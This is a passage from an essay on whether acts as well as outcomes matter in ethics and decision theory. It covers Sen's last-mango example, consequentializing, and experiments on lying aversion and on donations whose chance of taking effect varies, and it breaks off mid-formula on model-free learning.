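Broad also wanted to count the past. He thought it arbitrary to judge an act only by what follows from the decision to do it, as Russell and G. E. Moore did. He proposed that an act is right if the whole universe, past, present and future, is at least as good as it would be if the person did anything else. Motives then count, because they are part of the universe. A person who acts from a sense of duty may do right even though another act would have had better effects, but sufficiently bad effects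 can outweigh any motive. For example, Broad thought that the Spanish inquisitor Torquemada had good motives but almost certainly acted wrongly.

By this standard, the borrower may be right to refuse to lie if the goodness of his motive outweighs his family's suffering. But Broad and Ross would still disagree about why the woman has a duty to repay her £50. Ross holds that her promise is itself a reason to pay, whereas on Broad's definition it can matter only by making the universe as a whole better or worse.

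## The last mango in the bowl: counting the act as part of the outcome

Broad judged an act by the whole universe in which it occurs, so the act itself could count for or against doing it. The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar idea by thinking about manners. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he describes a person who prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from a basket, though she would be very pleased if someone else forced it on her.

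She seems to be choosing by the act, since she would take the mango if she cared only about which fruit she ends up eating. But taking it would also make it true that she took the last one, and she may prefer a world in which that isn't true. On this description she chooses by results, and it becomes hard to say what choosing by the act would be.

### The same mango in two bowls

Suppose she is at a party where each guest may take one piece of fruit. If she reaches the bowl early, it holds two mangoes and an apple. If she reaches it late, someone has already taken one of the mangoes.

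| What is in the bowl | What she takes |
|---|---|
| Mango 1, mango 2, apple | Mango 1 |
| Mango 1, apple | Apple |

Economists usually expect choices to follow a rule that Sen called *property α*. Under this rule, someone who chooses an option from a larger set also chooses it from any smaller set that contains it. In an earlier book, Sen gave the example that a world champion who is Pakistani must also be the champion of Pakistan.

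The guest breaks this rule because she takes mango 1 from the fuller bowl but rejects it in the emptier one. The first choice implies that mango 1 ranks at least as high as the apple, and the second implies that the apple ranks higher, so no ranking of the three pieces of fruit fits both choices. Hammond used a version of the same rule to derive a ranking.

A preference is *menu-dependent* if it varies with what else is on offer, and *chooser-dependent* if it varies with who chooses. The guest's preference between mango 1 and the apple is both. It changes when the second mango is gone. With one mango left, it also changes if the host serves her himself, because she then hopes to get the mango.

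Menu dependence doesn't prove that someone is choosing an act for what it is. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance asks you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may stay at home instead, because you have learned something about him from the offer and now expect a different sort of afternoon. The mango case is different because the guest learns nothing new about mangoes when only one is left.

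Sen distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, which is how things end up, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how they got there. These correspond roughly to the narrow and the broad outcome. Here the culmination outcome is a mango or an apple on her plate, while the comprehensive outcome includes who put it there and what remained in the bowl.

She can rank comprehensive outcomes without contradiction. She would rather take a mango while another remains, or be given the last one by the host, than take an apple, but she would rather take an apple than take the last mango herself. Taking mango 1 from the fuller bowl is now a different outcome from taking it from the emptier one, so she no longer breaks property α. Sen thinks she may well be maximising, as long as the description of what she maximises includes the process of choice.

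### Four reasons for leaving it

Sen offers four explanations of this kind of behaviour, using the example of a guest at a garden party who won't rush to the most comfortable chair. With the fruit, the guest may expect to gain later from a reputation for being considerate. She may dislike the looks she would get as she reached for the last mango. She may think it wrong to deprive the others. Or she may be following a rule of good manners, without expecting anything from it or having any particular moral view about it.

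The first two explanations appeal to results in the ordinary sense. If she were alone in the room and nobody would ever find out, neither would give her a reason to leave the mango. The third may also appeal to a result, since her restraint lets somebody else have the mango. To test this, suppose the other guests have gone home and the host is about to throw the leftover fruit away. A guest who wanted someone else to enjoy the mango would now eat it. If she still left it, her choice would be harder to explain by results.

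If she is following a rule, it seems natural to describe her choice in two steps. She first sets aside the options the rule forbids, then takes whichever of the rest she likes best. Her ranking of fruit never changes, and mangoes stay at the top. Sen calls this a *self-imposed constraint*.

He shows that a menu-dependent ranking can always reproduce the choices that such a constraint produces. For each menu, the ranking puts whatever she takes under the constraint above everything else on that menu. It puts a mango first when there are two mangoes in the bowl, and the apple first when there is only one mango. Someone who saw only her choices couldn't tell whether she was obeying a rule or acting on a preference that changed with the menu.

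Sen calls the constructed ranking an "as if" preference, and he didn't think the formal equivalence explained why the guest acts as she does. A guest who obeys the rule may look longingly at the mango while she eats her apple, but one whose preference has really changed would feel no such regret.

### Making the killing count

Moral philosophers use the same redescription for more serious choices. In the trolley case, a bystander who pushes the large man off the footbridge produces the better narrow outcome, one death instead of five. A consequentialist who thinks pushing is wrong can count the push as a bad part of the outcome. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a moral view.

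In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier gave the standard method for counting an act as part of its outcome: take the features of the action that a theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences" (quoted in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*). For example, a theory that forbids breaking promises becomes a theory on which a broken promise is a bad consequence.

If each death counts as 1 unit of badness and a killing adds *k* units to the death it causes, pushing has a badness of 1 + *k* and refusing has a badness of 5. The bystander should refuse if *k* is greater than 4, meaning that the killing itself adds more badness than four deaths. With a thousand workers on the track, *k* would have to be greater than 999.

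If no number of lives could justify the push, no finite *k* is large enough. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a similar treatment of an absolute ban on lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But two infinitely bad lies then seem no worse than one. Dreier suggested giving the forbidden act *lexical* priority, which means comparing the options on that feature first and using other results only to break ties. A person who can't avoid lying then has a reason to tell one lie rather than two.

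Counting the act as part of the outcome creates a problem when one killing would prevent several others. Muñoz gives two variations on the footbridge case. In the first, a villain started the trolley to murder the five workers. In the second, the bystander started it herself and has since repented. Common sense still seems to forbid her to push the large man, but pushing him now gives the better total, because it results in one killing instead of five.

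| Who started the trolley | Badness if she pushes | Badness if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 + *k* | 5 |
| A villain | 1 + *k* | 5 + 5*k* |
| The bystander, earlier | 1 + *k* | 5 + 5*k* |

In the second and third rows, pushing ranks higher however bad a killing is, because refusing leads to five of them. The ranking can forbid the push in the villain's case only if it is relative to the agent, so that the bystander counts *k* only for killings of her own. Refusing then scores 5 again. But that doesn't help in the last case, where all the killings are hers. There the ranking has to be relative to the time as well, so that she counts *k* only for a killing she would commit now.

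The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry describes a rationale for the first of these adjustments, which might otherwise seem ad hoc. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. An onlooker should prefer one broken promise to two. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, which gives him a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs.

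Hurley finds it unclear what this preference amounts to. If Abe keeps his promise, the outcome may be worse overall than if he breaks it, and worse for Abe too. A defender has to say that the outcome is still better *relative to* Abe, and Hurley doubts that we know how to find out whether that is true. Abe's sense of responsibility is easy enough to understand, but it is hard to explain as a fact about how good an outcome is, because it seems to be a fact about which promise is his to keep.

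*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes assessing states of affairs under first-person descriptions instead of using relative values. "Abe breaks a promise" and "I break a promise" describe the same event when Abe is the speaker, but he may care about it specifically under the second description. The paper argues that moral theories, consequentialist or not, get their constraints from this first-person way of thinking.

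### Theories that resist the recipe

The philosopher Douglas Portmore thinks the recipe works very widely. *Going Algorithmic* quotes his claim that every remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart on which the same acts are right and wrong. Brown disagrees, although he tries to make finding a counterpart as easy as he can. He lets the outcome of an act be an entire possible world, and asks only for a single complete ranking of worlds on which the right acts are exactly those with the best outcomes. He doesn't require that the acts be right *because* their outcomes are best.

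He proves that a theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: two people who could bring about the same worlds ought to make the same choice among them.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

A theory that forbids people to violate rights, even to prevent more violations, fails the first condition. Suppose you violate a right and I don't in one world, and I violate a right and you don't in another. Under this theory, I ought to choose the first world and you ought to choose the second. A theory that forbids all violations of rights without exception can fail the second condition, if a person sometimes has no option that respects everyone's rights. The theory then rules out all of her options, but any ranking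 of a finite set of worlds has at least one at the top, so at least one option would be permitted.

Brown illustrates the third condition with a theory on which an act is good enough if it produces at least 80% of the greatest total well-being available. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 80 isn't good enough. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is available and right in both cases. A fixed ranking that places it above the option worth 80 in the first case must also do so in the second.

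The guest's choices follow a similar pattern, since the apple becomes acceptable when the other mango is gone. She avoided the charge of inconsistency by counting the contents of the bowl as part of the outcome. Someone who is content with 80% of the maximum could try the same defense, and say that producing 80 when 120 was possible is a different outcome from producing 80 when the maximum was 100.

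Brown's model doesn't allow this, because he assumes that any agent could face a choice among any finite set of worlds, including worlds in which she doesn't exist. He admits he could have been more permissive. If nobody else could ever choose among exactly the worlds open to me, agent neutrality would rule out nothing. Dominance would also rule out nothing if each world could appear on only one menu. So the number of theories the recipe fails for depends on how much of the situation a consequentialist may count as part of an outcome.

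Brown also considers whether values relative to the agent could save the theory about rights. Two runners can both want to win a race, though only one can, and perhaps we should all likewise maximise "respecting rights", each by respecting them ourselves. But he shows that this doesn't produce a single ranking, because what anyone ought to do doesn't depend on whether Abe's breaking a promise, from Abe's standpoint, ranks above or below Bert's breaking one, from Bert's. So if one ranking fits the theory, many do. Brown thinks it better to say that each person ought to maximise a different thing. If he is right, the treatment of the villain's trolley gives up the idea that there is one good for everyone to promote.

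### What may count as a different outcome

If any feature of an act can count as part of its outcome, every choice can be described as a choice of the best outcome. Whatever a person does, we can include "she did that" in the description of one outcome and rank that outcome highest. This would work for throwing a pair of shoes into the sea as well as for following a carefully planned career, and it would let us fit a utility function to anything a machine does. Judging acts by their outcomes would then be compatible with every way of choosing.

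It would also undo Hammond's result. The traveller's preferences among three cities ran in a circle. If the outcome includes the city she turned down, "Amsterdam instead of Bangkok" is a different outcome from "Amsterdam instead of Cardiff", and she has six outcomes to rank instead of three. She prefers one outcome to the other in each of three separate pairs, so her preferences no longer form a circle.

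Brown answers one version of the charge. Suppose that "the good" simply means the thing we ought to maximise. Consequentialism is then the claim that we ought to maximise the thing we ought to maximise. This sounds like a tautology, but it is true only if there is exactly one such thing. Brown compares phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists introduced as the substance that burning releases. The sentence "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" is false because there is no such substance, even though it sounds impossible to deny.

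This shows that a moral theory can fail to fit a ranking of worlds. The traveller's choices still fit a ranking once the outcomes include what she gave up, so restricting her choices requires a rule about when two outcomes may count as different.

The philosopher John Broome proposed such a rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His rule is that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, Maurice goes to the mountains because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

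Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is worse than staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. On Broome's rule, this defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about the difference. Caring about it may be rational if turning down the mountains really is cowardly. If Maurice has no such reason and only wants to avoid a charge of inconsistency, both ways of staying at home count as the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

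The rule helps the guest, because taking the last mango leaves none for anyone else and may be rude, so it seems rational to distinguish it from taking one of two. It doesn't help the traveller. Amsterdam has the same canals whether she turned down Bangkok or Cardiff to go there, so she has to count it as one outcome unless she has a further reason to distinguish the two cases, such as a cousin in Cardiff whom she would be snubbing.

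Maurice can never choose between his two evenings at home, because one is available only when the alternative is Rome and the other only when it is mountains. His choices therefore can't reveal which he prefers, and we have to judge which he has reason to prefer. Broome concluded that consistency alone constrains preferences very little. If rational people may have any preferences they like as long as the preferences fit together, almost any preferences can be made to fit.

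Broome's rule therefore keeps redescription from becoming trivial, but it requires us to judge the act first. Before we can decide whether "she took the last mango" may appear in the outcome, we must decide whether it makes sense to object to taking the last mango. Putting the act into the outcome then records the objection and lets us calculate with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference between verdicts and reasons with a theory that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to obey the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which she doesn't. The believer says that lying is wrong because God wills us not to lie, while the consequentialist says it is wrong because a better outcome was available. The two theories forbid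 the same acts but give someone who is tempted to lie different reasons not to.

### Running in order to run

Muñoz thinks that redescription harms the view it is supposed to protect. Consequentialism attracts even people who dislike many of its verdicts, because it seems hard to believe that bringing about the best outcome could be wrong. He argues that this idea is compelling only if we accept a view of action he calls *Action as Production*. On this view, to do something just is to aim at producing some state of affairs, and two acts can differ only if they aim at producing different ones.

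Several philosophers move from action to ethics in passing remarks. Mill writes that "all action is for the sake of some end", and thinks it natural to suppose that rules of action take their whole character from that end. Portmore reasons in nearly the same words. He says that we affect how the world goes through our actions, and that when we act intentionally we always aim to make it go a certain way. He concludes that it is natural to suppose that our reasons for action depend on which possible worlds we have reason to prefer. Even Judith Jarvis Thomson, who was no consequentialist, saw some force in this. She wrote that if to act just is to make the world go differently, what to do seems to depend only on how the world would go.

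People sometimes seem to act without wanting any further result, and Portmore allows for that. He says a person may run "merely for the sake of bringing it about that one runs". On this account, the dancer in her kitchen dances in order to bring it about that she dances.

If the end of an action can be the action itself, Mill's premise that everyone acts for an end is much easier to accept, but also less useful. A Kantian can agree with it and add that the honest borrower's end is to deal honestly. By Mill's inference, the borrower's rule then takes its character from honest dealing, which the Kantian already believed. The inference supports consequentialism only if ends are results in some narrower sense.

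Muñoz argues that if acting is producing, killing one person to save five can't be worse than letting one die to save five. On this view of action, the killing could be worse only if what follows were different or the acts themselves differed. What follows is the same, since one person dies and five live. And if acts differ only in what they aim to produce, two acts with the same narrow outcome don't differ in themselves either.

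A defender may object that the broad outcomes do differ, because a killing produces a killing and a letting-die produces a letting-die. Muñoz replies that this objection assumes the difference it is meant to explain. Someone who thought the two were the same act under different names could say that each "produces itself" and still find no difference in their outcomes. Something else must first separate them, such as whether the victim was already in danger, or what the act expresses about his standing.

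Muñoz argues that killing and letting die need not differ physically. The bystander has to move her arms to push the man, while she can let someone die without moving, but Muñoz imagines a supervillain who can make people disappear by willing it. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and he saves them by making a sixth disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five. In both cases the villain doesn't move, five people live and one is gone. The villain himself then vanishes at once, so that his memories don't differ either. Many people would still say that he killed someone in the first case and only let someone die in the second.

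The one remaining difference is that, in the first case, the sixth person was safe until the villain acted. A consequentialist could stretch the outcome to include this fact about the past. But if the past can make an act wrong when everything after it is the same, Muñoz says, it functions as a responsive reason, as a promise or a right does. The consequentialist can then no longer object that such considerations are the wrong kind to count.

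The supervillain example is strange, and someone without firm intuitions about it may say that the two cases are morally the same. Muñoz is arguing against consequentialists who agree that killing is worse but still insist that only outcomes could matter, not against those who see no moral difference. The guest faces a milder version of the choice. If she thinks taking the last mango is worse than getting it from the host, even though the same mango lands on the same plate, she already thinks that what people do matters apart from where the fruit ends up.

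Hurley criticizes the description of the runner. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called cases like this "degenerate", meaning that a person promotes the occurrence of an act simply by performing it. For Hurley, the runner brings about her run only in the minimal sense in which anyone who acts brings about her action. He points out that, on this description, keeping a promise has to be both the result a person wants and her means of getting it.

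If she were after the result, hypnosis or a drug might make her keep her promise more reliably than her own good intentions would. A defender can reply that the valuable result is her keeping it for the right reasons, such as respect for the person she promised. Hurley accepts this but says the defender has now conceded the point. If she acts out of respect, she already has her reason to keep the promise, and a further wish to make herself keep it adds nothing.

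He also thinks the account reverses the order of explanation. It seems good that she keeps her promise because she has good reason to keep it. On the account he rejects, she has good reason to keep it because it would be good if she did.

People sometimes treat their own good conduct as a result to bring about. A guest who knows she is weak around mangoes may sit at the far end of the room so that she doesn't take the last one. That is sensible, but it is a different action from leaving the mango when it is in front of her. The comparison supports Hurley, because managing one's future behaviour is a recognisable activity with its own methods, and most people who keep promises or leave mangoes aren't doing it.

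### Maximising without aiming at results

Even if Hurley is right, Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* (Decision Theory and Ethics), holds that a person who acts on such reasons has a place in decision theory. He believes that consequentialism is false as a theory of both rationality and morality, and also that rational people maximise subjective value.

He imagines a person with three possible actions, u, v and w, which lead with certainty to three states of the world, x, y and z. She prefers x to y and y to z. But u is an act of theft and the others aren't. She respects the commandment not to steal, so she prefers doing v to doing u, even though she prefers the state that u leads to.

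| Action | Leads to | Her ranking of the states | Her ranking of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (theft) | x | First | Below v |
| v | y | Second | First |
| w | z | Third | Below v |

Neither of her rankings is circular, and neither leaves her unable to act. Yet standard decision theory can't represent her preferences, because it identifies each action with the results it may have. If u just is the prospect of x, and v just is the prospect of y, she can't prefer x to y and also prefer v to u. Nida-Rümelin finds it unacceptable for a theory to exclude her by definition, since she seems perfectly reasonable.

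His solution is to keep the consistency requirements and apply them to her preferences among actions. If those preferences are coherent, a numerical function can represent them, and she will act as though she maximised it. The numbers reflect whatever reasons she has, including the commandment, and needn't measure how good the results are. He thinks Savage's theory builds in a concern for consequences and Jeffrey's doesn't, which fits with Jeffrey letting "I walk" have its own desirability.

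A consequentialist could include the theft in x and reach the same choices, and the two methods may work about equally well for calculation. An advantage of Nida-Rümelin's method is that it doesn't change what the person says she prefers. She can admit that she would be happier in the state that stealing leads to, just as Sen's rule-following guest can admit that she would rather be eating the mango.

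Defenders of redescription can reply that they never meant "outcome" in the narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that early utilitarians looked only at what an act causes because they cared only about pleasure and pain, and that someone who cares about more than pleasure has no reason to do the same. She may care whether an act keeps a promise or compensates the victim of an old injustice, and an outcome in the broad sense can include both.

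Consequentializers can also look for a different source of the theory's appeal. They may say it seems odd for a person to be required to do one thing when, all things considered, she has more reason to want the world in which she does another. This thought links action to preference without claiming that acting is only a matter of producing outcomes. Muñoz allows that consequentializers might find a new argument of this kind, and he leaves open that the notion of a responsive reason may have its own problems.

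This version of the view may well be coherent, but it gives up the contrast the original argument relied on, between looking at what an action leads to and looking at the action alone. If the outcome includes the action, a person who judges by outcomes can still look at the action, and she may have Abe's kind of reason for ranking the outcome as she does. The guest can agree that, all things considered, she prefers the evening when she leaves the mango, but to explain why, she will still have to say something about taking the last one.

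## Experiments that separate the act from its result

A guest who leaves the last mango may not know whether she minds taking it or minds what would happen if she did. An experimenter can investigate this by keeping the results of a choice the same and changing what people have to do to get them. If people then choose differently, they care about more than those results. Many of these experiments involve lying or giving away money, because the experimenter can state the results exactly.

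### Taking money and lying for it

In *Deception* (2005), Gneezy wanted to know where real people fall between two extremes. Augustine and Kant condemned every lie, while the selfish agent of economic theory doesn't care about anyone else's well-being.

In Gneezy's game, a sender and a receiver earn money from one of two options, and only the sender knows what each option pays. She tells the receiver that either option A or option B will earn him more, and he then chooses one. Option A is always better for him, so a sender who says B is lying. Gneezy also let other participants choose between the same options directly, without sending a message.

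| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Chose B directly | Lied to get B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 66% | 36% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 42% | 17% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 90% | 52% |

In every row, fewer people lied to get option B than chose it directly. The payments are the same either way, so many people seem to object to the lie itself. But results also matter. When senders could gain only $1, 36% lied if it would cost the receiver $1, and 17% lied if it would cost him $10.

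Gneezy took this to mean that people weigh what a lie gains them against the harm it does. In 2009, the economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik pointed out that the figures also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result. If 45% of people never lie, the rates of lying should be 55% of the rates at which people chose B directly, or about 36%, 23% and 50%. The largest gap from the actual figures, in the middle row, is four or five of the 75 senders. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and couldn't reject the simpler account with the new data either.

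On their account, some people rule out lying, much as Sen's guest rules out taking the last mango, and the others consider only who gets what, so nobody has to weigh honesty against money.

Both accounts assume that senders expect receivers to believe them. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia acknowledge that some senders may tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to follow the message. A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what she recommends can deceive him by telling the truth.

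A lie also misleads the receiver, a result that the table leaves out. Some economists explain the main pattern in these data by senders' guilt about letting the receiver down, which would mean that senders are avoiding a result of the lie. Guilt would also explain why people who hate lying can happily bluff at poker, where nobody is relying on them to be honest.

### Lies that benefit both people

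Researchers can reduce the role of guilt by studying lies that help the listener. In *White Lies* (2012), Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy ask whether a supervisor should give an employee truthful feedback that could damage his confidence and future work. They call a lie that benefits both the liar and the listener a *Pareto white lie*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

Vanberg's *Who never tells a lie?* describes an experiment in which a sender learns that a die has landed on 2 and tells a receiver that it landed on some number from 1 to 6. The receiver, who hasn't seen the die, then picks a number. Each of them gets $20 if he picks 2 and $30 if he picks any other number. He doesn't know about these payments, so a sender who expects him to believe her can earn each of them an extra $10 by lying.

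Of the 102 senders, 35% told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people are averse to lying regardless of its results. They also found that some people would tell a lie that cost them a little if it helped the other person a lot, so not everyone treats honesty as an absolute rule.

The conclusion about honesty depends on what the senders expected. Let *q* be the probability that the receiver picks the number he hears. If the sender truthfully reports a 2, he picks 2 with probability *q*. If she reports a 5, he can pick 2 only by ignoring her and happening to choose it from the other five numbers, which has probability (1 − *q*)/5. Telling the truth therefore costs them money on average only if

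*q* > (1 − *q*)/5, which means *q* > 1/6.

A sender who is sure the receiver will ignore her earns more on average by telling the truth. She and the receiver then each get $30 for certain, compared with an average of $28 if she lies.

Vanberg repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 106 senders, using euros, and then asked what they had expected.

| | Expected the receiver to follow | Expected him not to follow | Total |
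|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Lied | 42 | 32 | 74 |

About 30% told the truth, close to the original figure. But three-quarters of these truth-tellers expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of them said they chose their message to get the most money. Vanberg estimated that between 6% and 16% of senders were averse to lying in itself, depending on how he treated the ambiguous answers.

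The senders answered these questions after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have invented a clever reason for a choice they had made out of honesty. Vanberg therefore designed two new experiments in which senders had good reason to expect receivers to follow their messages. In the main one, 36 people played eight rounds in fixed pairs and swapped roles halfway through. Both members of a pair knew they would always earn the same amount, but only the sender knew whether a right guess would earn them €12 each and a wrong one €6, or the reverse.

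Senders lied in all 72 rounds in which a wrong guess paid more, and in 67 of those rounds they expected the receiver to follow their message. In the other experiment, 40 people played a version in which receivers could first announce whether they would follow the message. Senders again lied every time a lie would benefit both players.

This is strong evidence that it's not common for people to refuse to lie whatever the results, but it can't rule out that a few do. Even if 4% of people would never lie, there would be nearly a 5% chance that none of them were among the 76 participants in the two experiments.

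The new design may also have changed the act. The instructions called each pair a "team", and receivers knew that senders wanted what was good for both of them, so "The number rolled is 5" could work as advice to pick 5. After a few rounds, a receiver would know that his partner's messages were sometimes false and might follow them anyway. A person who would never deceive a friend could send a false message without feeling that she had deceived anyone. However, senders also lied in the first round of the main experiment, when a wrong guess paid more and the partners had no experience of each other.

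Vanberg thinks honest people may be committed to a rule against lying, rather than simply calculating results, and make exceptions when the rule obviously serves no purpose. In other experiments, some people are still honest when it costs them money. In one by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, people reported the roll of a die and could earn more by exaggerating. The researchers estimated that 39% told the truth, although a lie would not have hurt any other participant. Vanberg suggests that these people may have thought a lie would harm the experimenter.

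### Changing the chance that a gift takes effect

In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) built a different test around decisions that might never be read, since an unread decision, unlike a lie, can't mislead anyone. A participant decides how much of a sum to donate to charity and seals her decision in an envelope. With probability *p*, the researchers open the envelope and carry out her decision. Otherwise they shred it unread, and the charity receives an amount they fixed in advance.

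Suppose she has £10 and donates £*x*. Judged only by its result, her best donation is £2, and the value of the result is −(*x* − 2)². Judged only as an act, her best donation is £8, perhaps because she thinks that is what a decent person would give, and the value of the act is −(*x* − 8)². The donation has its result only if someone opens the envelope, but she makes the decision either way. She therefore maximises

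−*p*(*x* − 2)² − (*x* − 8)².

This leaves out the value of the fixed amount, which is the same whatever she writes. At the maximum, a small change in *x* makes no difference to the total, so

*p*(*x* − 2) + (*x* − 8) = 0, which gives *x* = (2*p* + 8)/(*p* + 1).

| Chance that the donation takes effect | Cares only about the result | Cares only about the act | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £2 | £8 | £5 |
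| 50% | £2 | £8 | £6 |
| 10% | £2 | £8 | About £7.50 |

If the donor cares only about the result, a lower probability that her decision is carried out reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit of giving an extra pound by the same proportion, so she has no reason to change her donation. If she cares only about the act, the probability is irrelevant. But if she cares about both, a lower probability makes the result count for less relative to the act, so her donation moves towards the amount she thinks she ought to give.

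A changing donation is therefore evidence of mixed motives, but a constant donation could come from either motive alone, or from both if they lead to the same amount. The probability that the envelope is opened has to be above zero, because otherwise someone who cared only about results would have no reason to write one figure rather than another.

Chen and Schonger use assumptions weaker than expected utility theory to prove that a person who cares only about results won't change her donation. She must have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over results and respect *stochastic dominance*, which means that if one lottery gives her at least as good a chance as another of reaching each level of her ranking, she likes it at least as much. If it also gives her a better chance of reaching some level, she prefers it. For example, if she would rather donate £2 than £5, she must also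 prefer a 10% chance of donating £2 to a 10% chance of donating £5 when the other 90% is the same in both cases. A person can make Allais's choices and still respect stochastic dominance.

Machina's mother doesn't respect it, because she prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child. A donor might similarly care about the charity's average income as well as what it actually receives. Suppose she wants it to receive £4 on average, and her decision has an 80% chance of taking effect. If the charity gets nothing when her decision doesn't take effect, she should donate £5, since 80% of £5 is £4. If it gets the full £10 instead, that contributes £2 to the average, so she should donate only £2.50. She would donate £4 in both cases if her decision were certain to take effect, so uncertainty can raise or lower her donation, depending on what the charity gets otherwise.

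The researchers tested both cases in Zurich. Participants aged 18 to 30 divided 20 Swiss francs, or 10 in one classroom session, between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. They saw the wheel that would decide whose envelopes to open, and they saw that the shredder really worked. These were the average donations as a share of the money available:

| Chance that the donation takes effect | Charity otherwise gets nothing | Charity otherwise gets everything |
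|---|---|---|
| 15 in 16 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 in 16 | 40% | 34% |

People donated more when their decision was less likely to count, whichever amount the charity would otherwise receive. Overall, the average donation was 25% at the higher probability and 38% at the lower one. Donors aiming at an average income for the charity would have given less in the right-hand column as the probability fell.

The evidence from Zurich is fairly weak because shredding the envelopes also destroyed most of the data. Of 264 decisions, the researchers could analyse only the 71 in envelopes they opened. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in their main regression and at the 5% level in a comparison of medians.

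A larger online experiment with 902 people found a similar pattern. Participants could share 50 cents with the Red Cross, and their decision had a 100%, 66%, 33%, 5% or 1% chance of taking effect. On average, they gave 18% of the money when their decision was certain to take effect and 27% when it had a 1% chance. This increase as the probability fell was significant at the 5% level, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation between people. The researchers could also see every decision, so some participants may have wanted to look generous.

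An audience can reverse the effect. In an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, recipients were in the room and knew how likely chance was to override a decision, but not whether it had. People gave more when their decision was more likely to count. Chen and Schonger attribute the reversal to the audience.

People might also think less carefully when a decision probably won't count, and fall back on a rule of thumb such as sharing equally. But in Zurich, participants spent about as long deciding at either probability, and those who took longer didn't give less. Online, the researchers could time only the whole session, so the check is less informative there.

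The harder objection is that the donor remembers her decision even if the envelope is shredded. She can write down a generous figure, enjoy feeling generous and probably keep her money. That feeling is a result of her decision, and she gets it whether or not anyone opens the envelope. Chen and Schonger distinguish a sense of duty from a wish to think well of oneself, but their experiments don't separate the two. That would require something like the drug offered to the dancer, here one that gave the donor the feeling of having been generous without her deciding anything.

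If the act matters to these donors, they also break Hammond's requirements when we describe outcomes narrowly. The donor in the worked example writes about £7.50 if she must decide before the spin of a wheel that has a 10% chance of selecting her, but she would write £5 if she could wait until it had selected her. Someone who judged only by results would write the same amount in both cases.

The same effect may influence other research, because experimenters often pay for only a random selection of choices, as Maoz and colleagues did with their donations. If a low chance of payment makes people more generous, such studies will overstate how much people give when every choice is paid. It could also have encouraged honesty in the white-lie experiment, where Erat and Gneezy paid only one participant in 20. A sender who expected the receiver to believe her gave up $10 by telling the truth if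 she was selected for payment, but only 50 cents on average. The chance of payment doesn't seem to explain why Vanberg found no such honesty in his main experiment, because he also paid for only one round in eight, so the truth cost a sender just €0.75 on average.

Decisions outside the laboratory sometimes follow a similar pattern. Theodore Bergstrom and colleagues found that people were less likely to join a bone marrow register if they came from ethnic groups whose members were more likely to be called to donate. Joining may feel like the right thing to do, while the surgery matters only if someone needs a match. But people can withdraw from a register, and nobody assigned them to groups at random, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the experiments. Voting may work the same way, since a smaller chance of deciding an election makes the result matter less but doesn't make having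 voted matter less.

Honesty and generosity may also go together. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) reports that people who refused to tell a lie that would help both sides tended to give and cooperate more in other games. So they don't seem unusually indifferent to others, although the correlation doesn't explain why they refused.

### Harmless acts that look violent

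In 2012, the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked participants to perform acts they knew would harm nobody, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter's face or hitting a realistic baby doll against a table.

The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of stress. The vessels narrowed more when participants performed these acts than when they watched someone else perform them or made harmless movements that took similar physical effort. If participants had been upset only by the thought of an injured victim, watching should have upset them about as much. They seemed averse to performing the acts themselves.

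Someone who performs the act might still imagine the victim more vividly than someone who watches, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out a response to imagined results. The experiment also measured a bodily reaction rather than a choice. A participant who feels dreadful as she picks up the fake gun but fires it anyway hasn't chosen an action for what it is.

Cushman has proposed an explanation that draws on research on learning. *Act versus Impact*, by Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman, describes two processes that can guide a decision. A *model-based* process predicts the rewards and punishments an action will bring. A *model-free* process uses a value already attached to the action, without making a prediction.

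In standard theories of learning, a model-free process gets these values from past results. Each time someone performs an action, its stored value moves part of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value),

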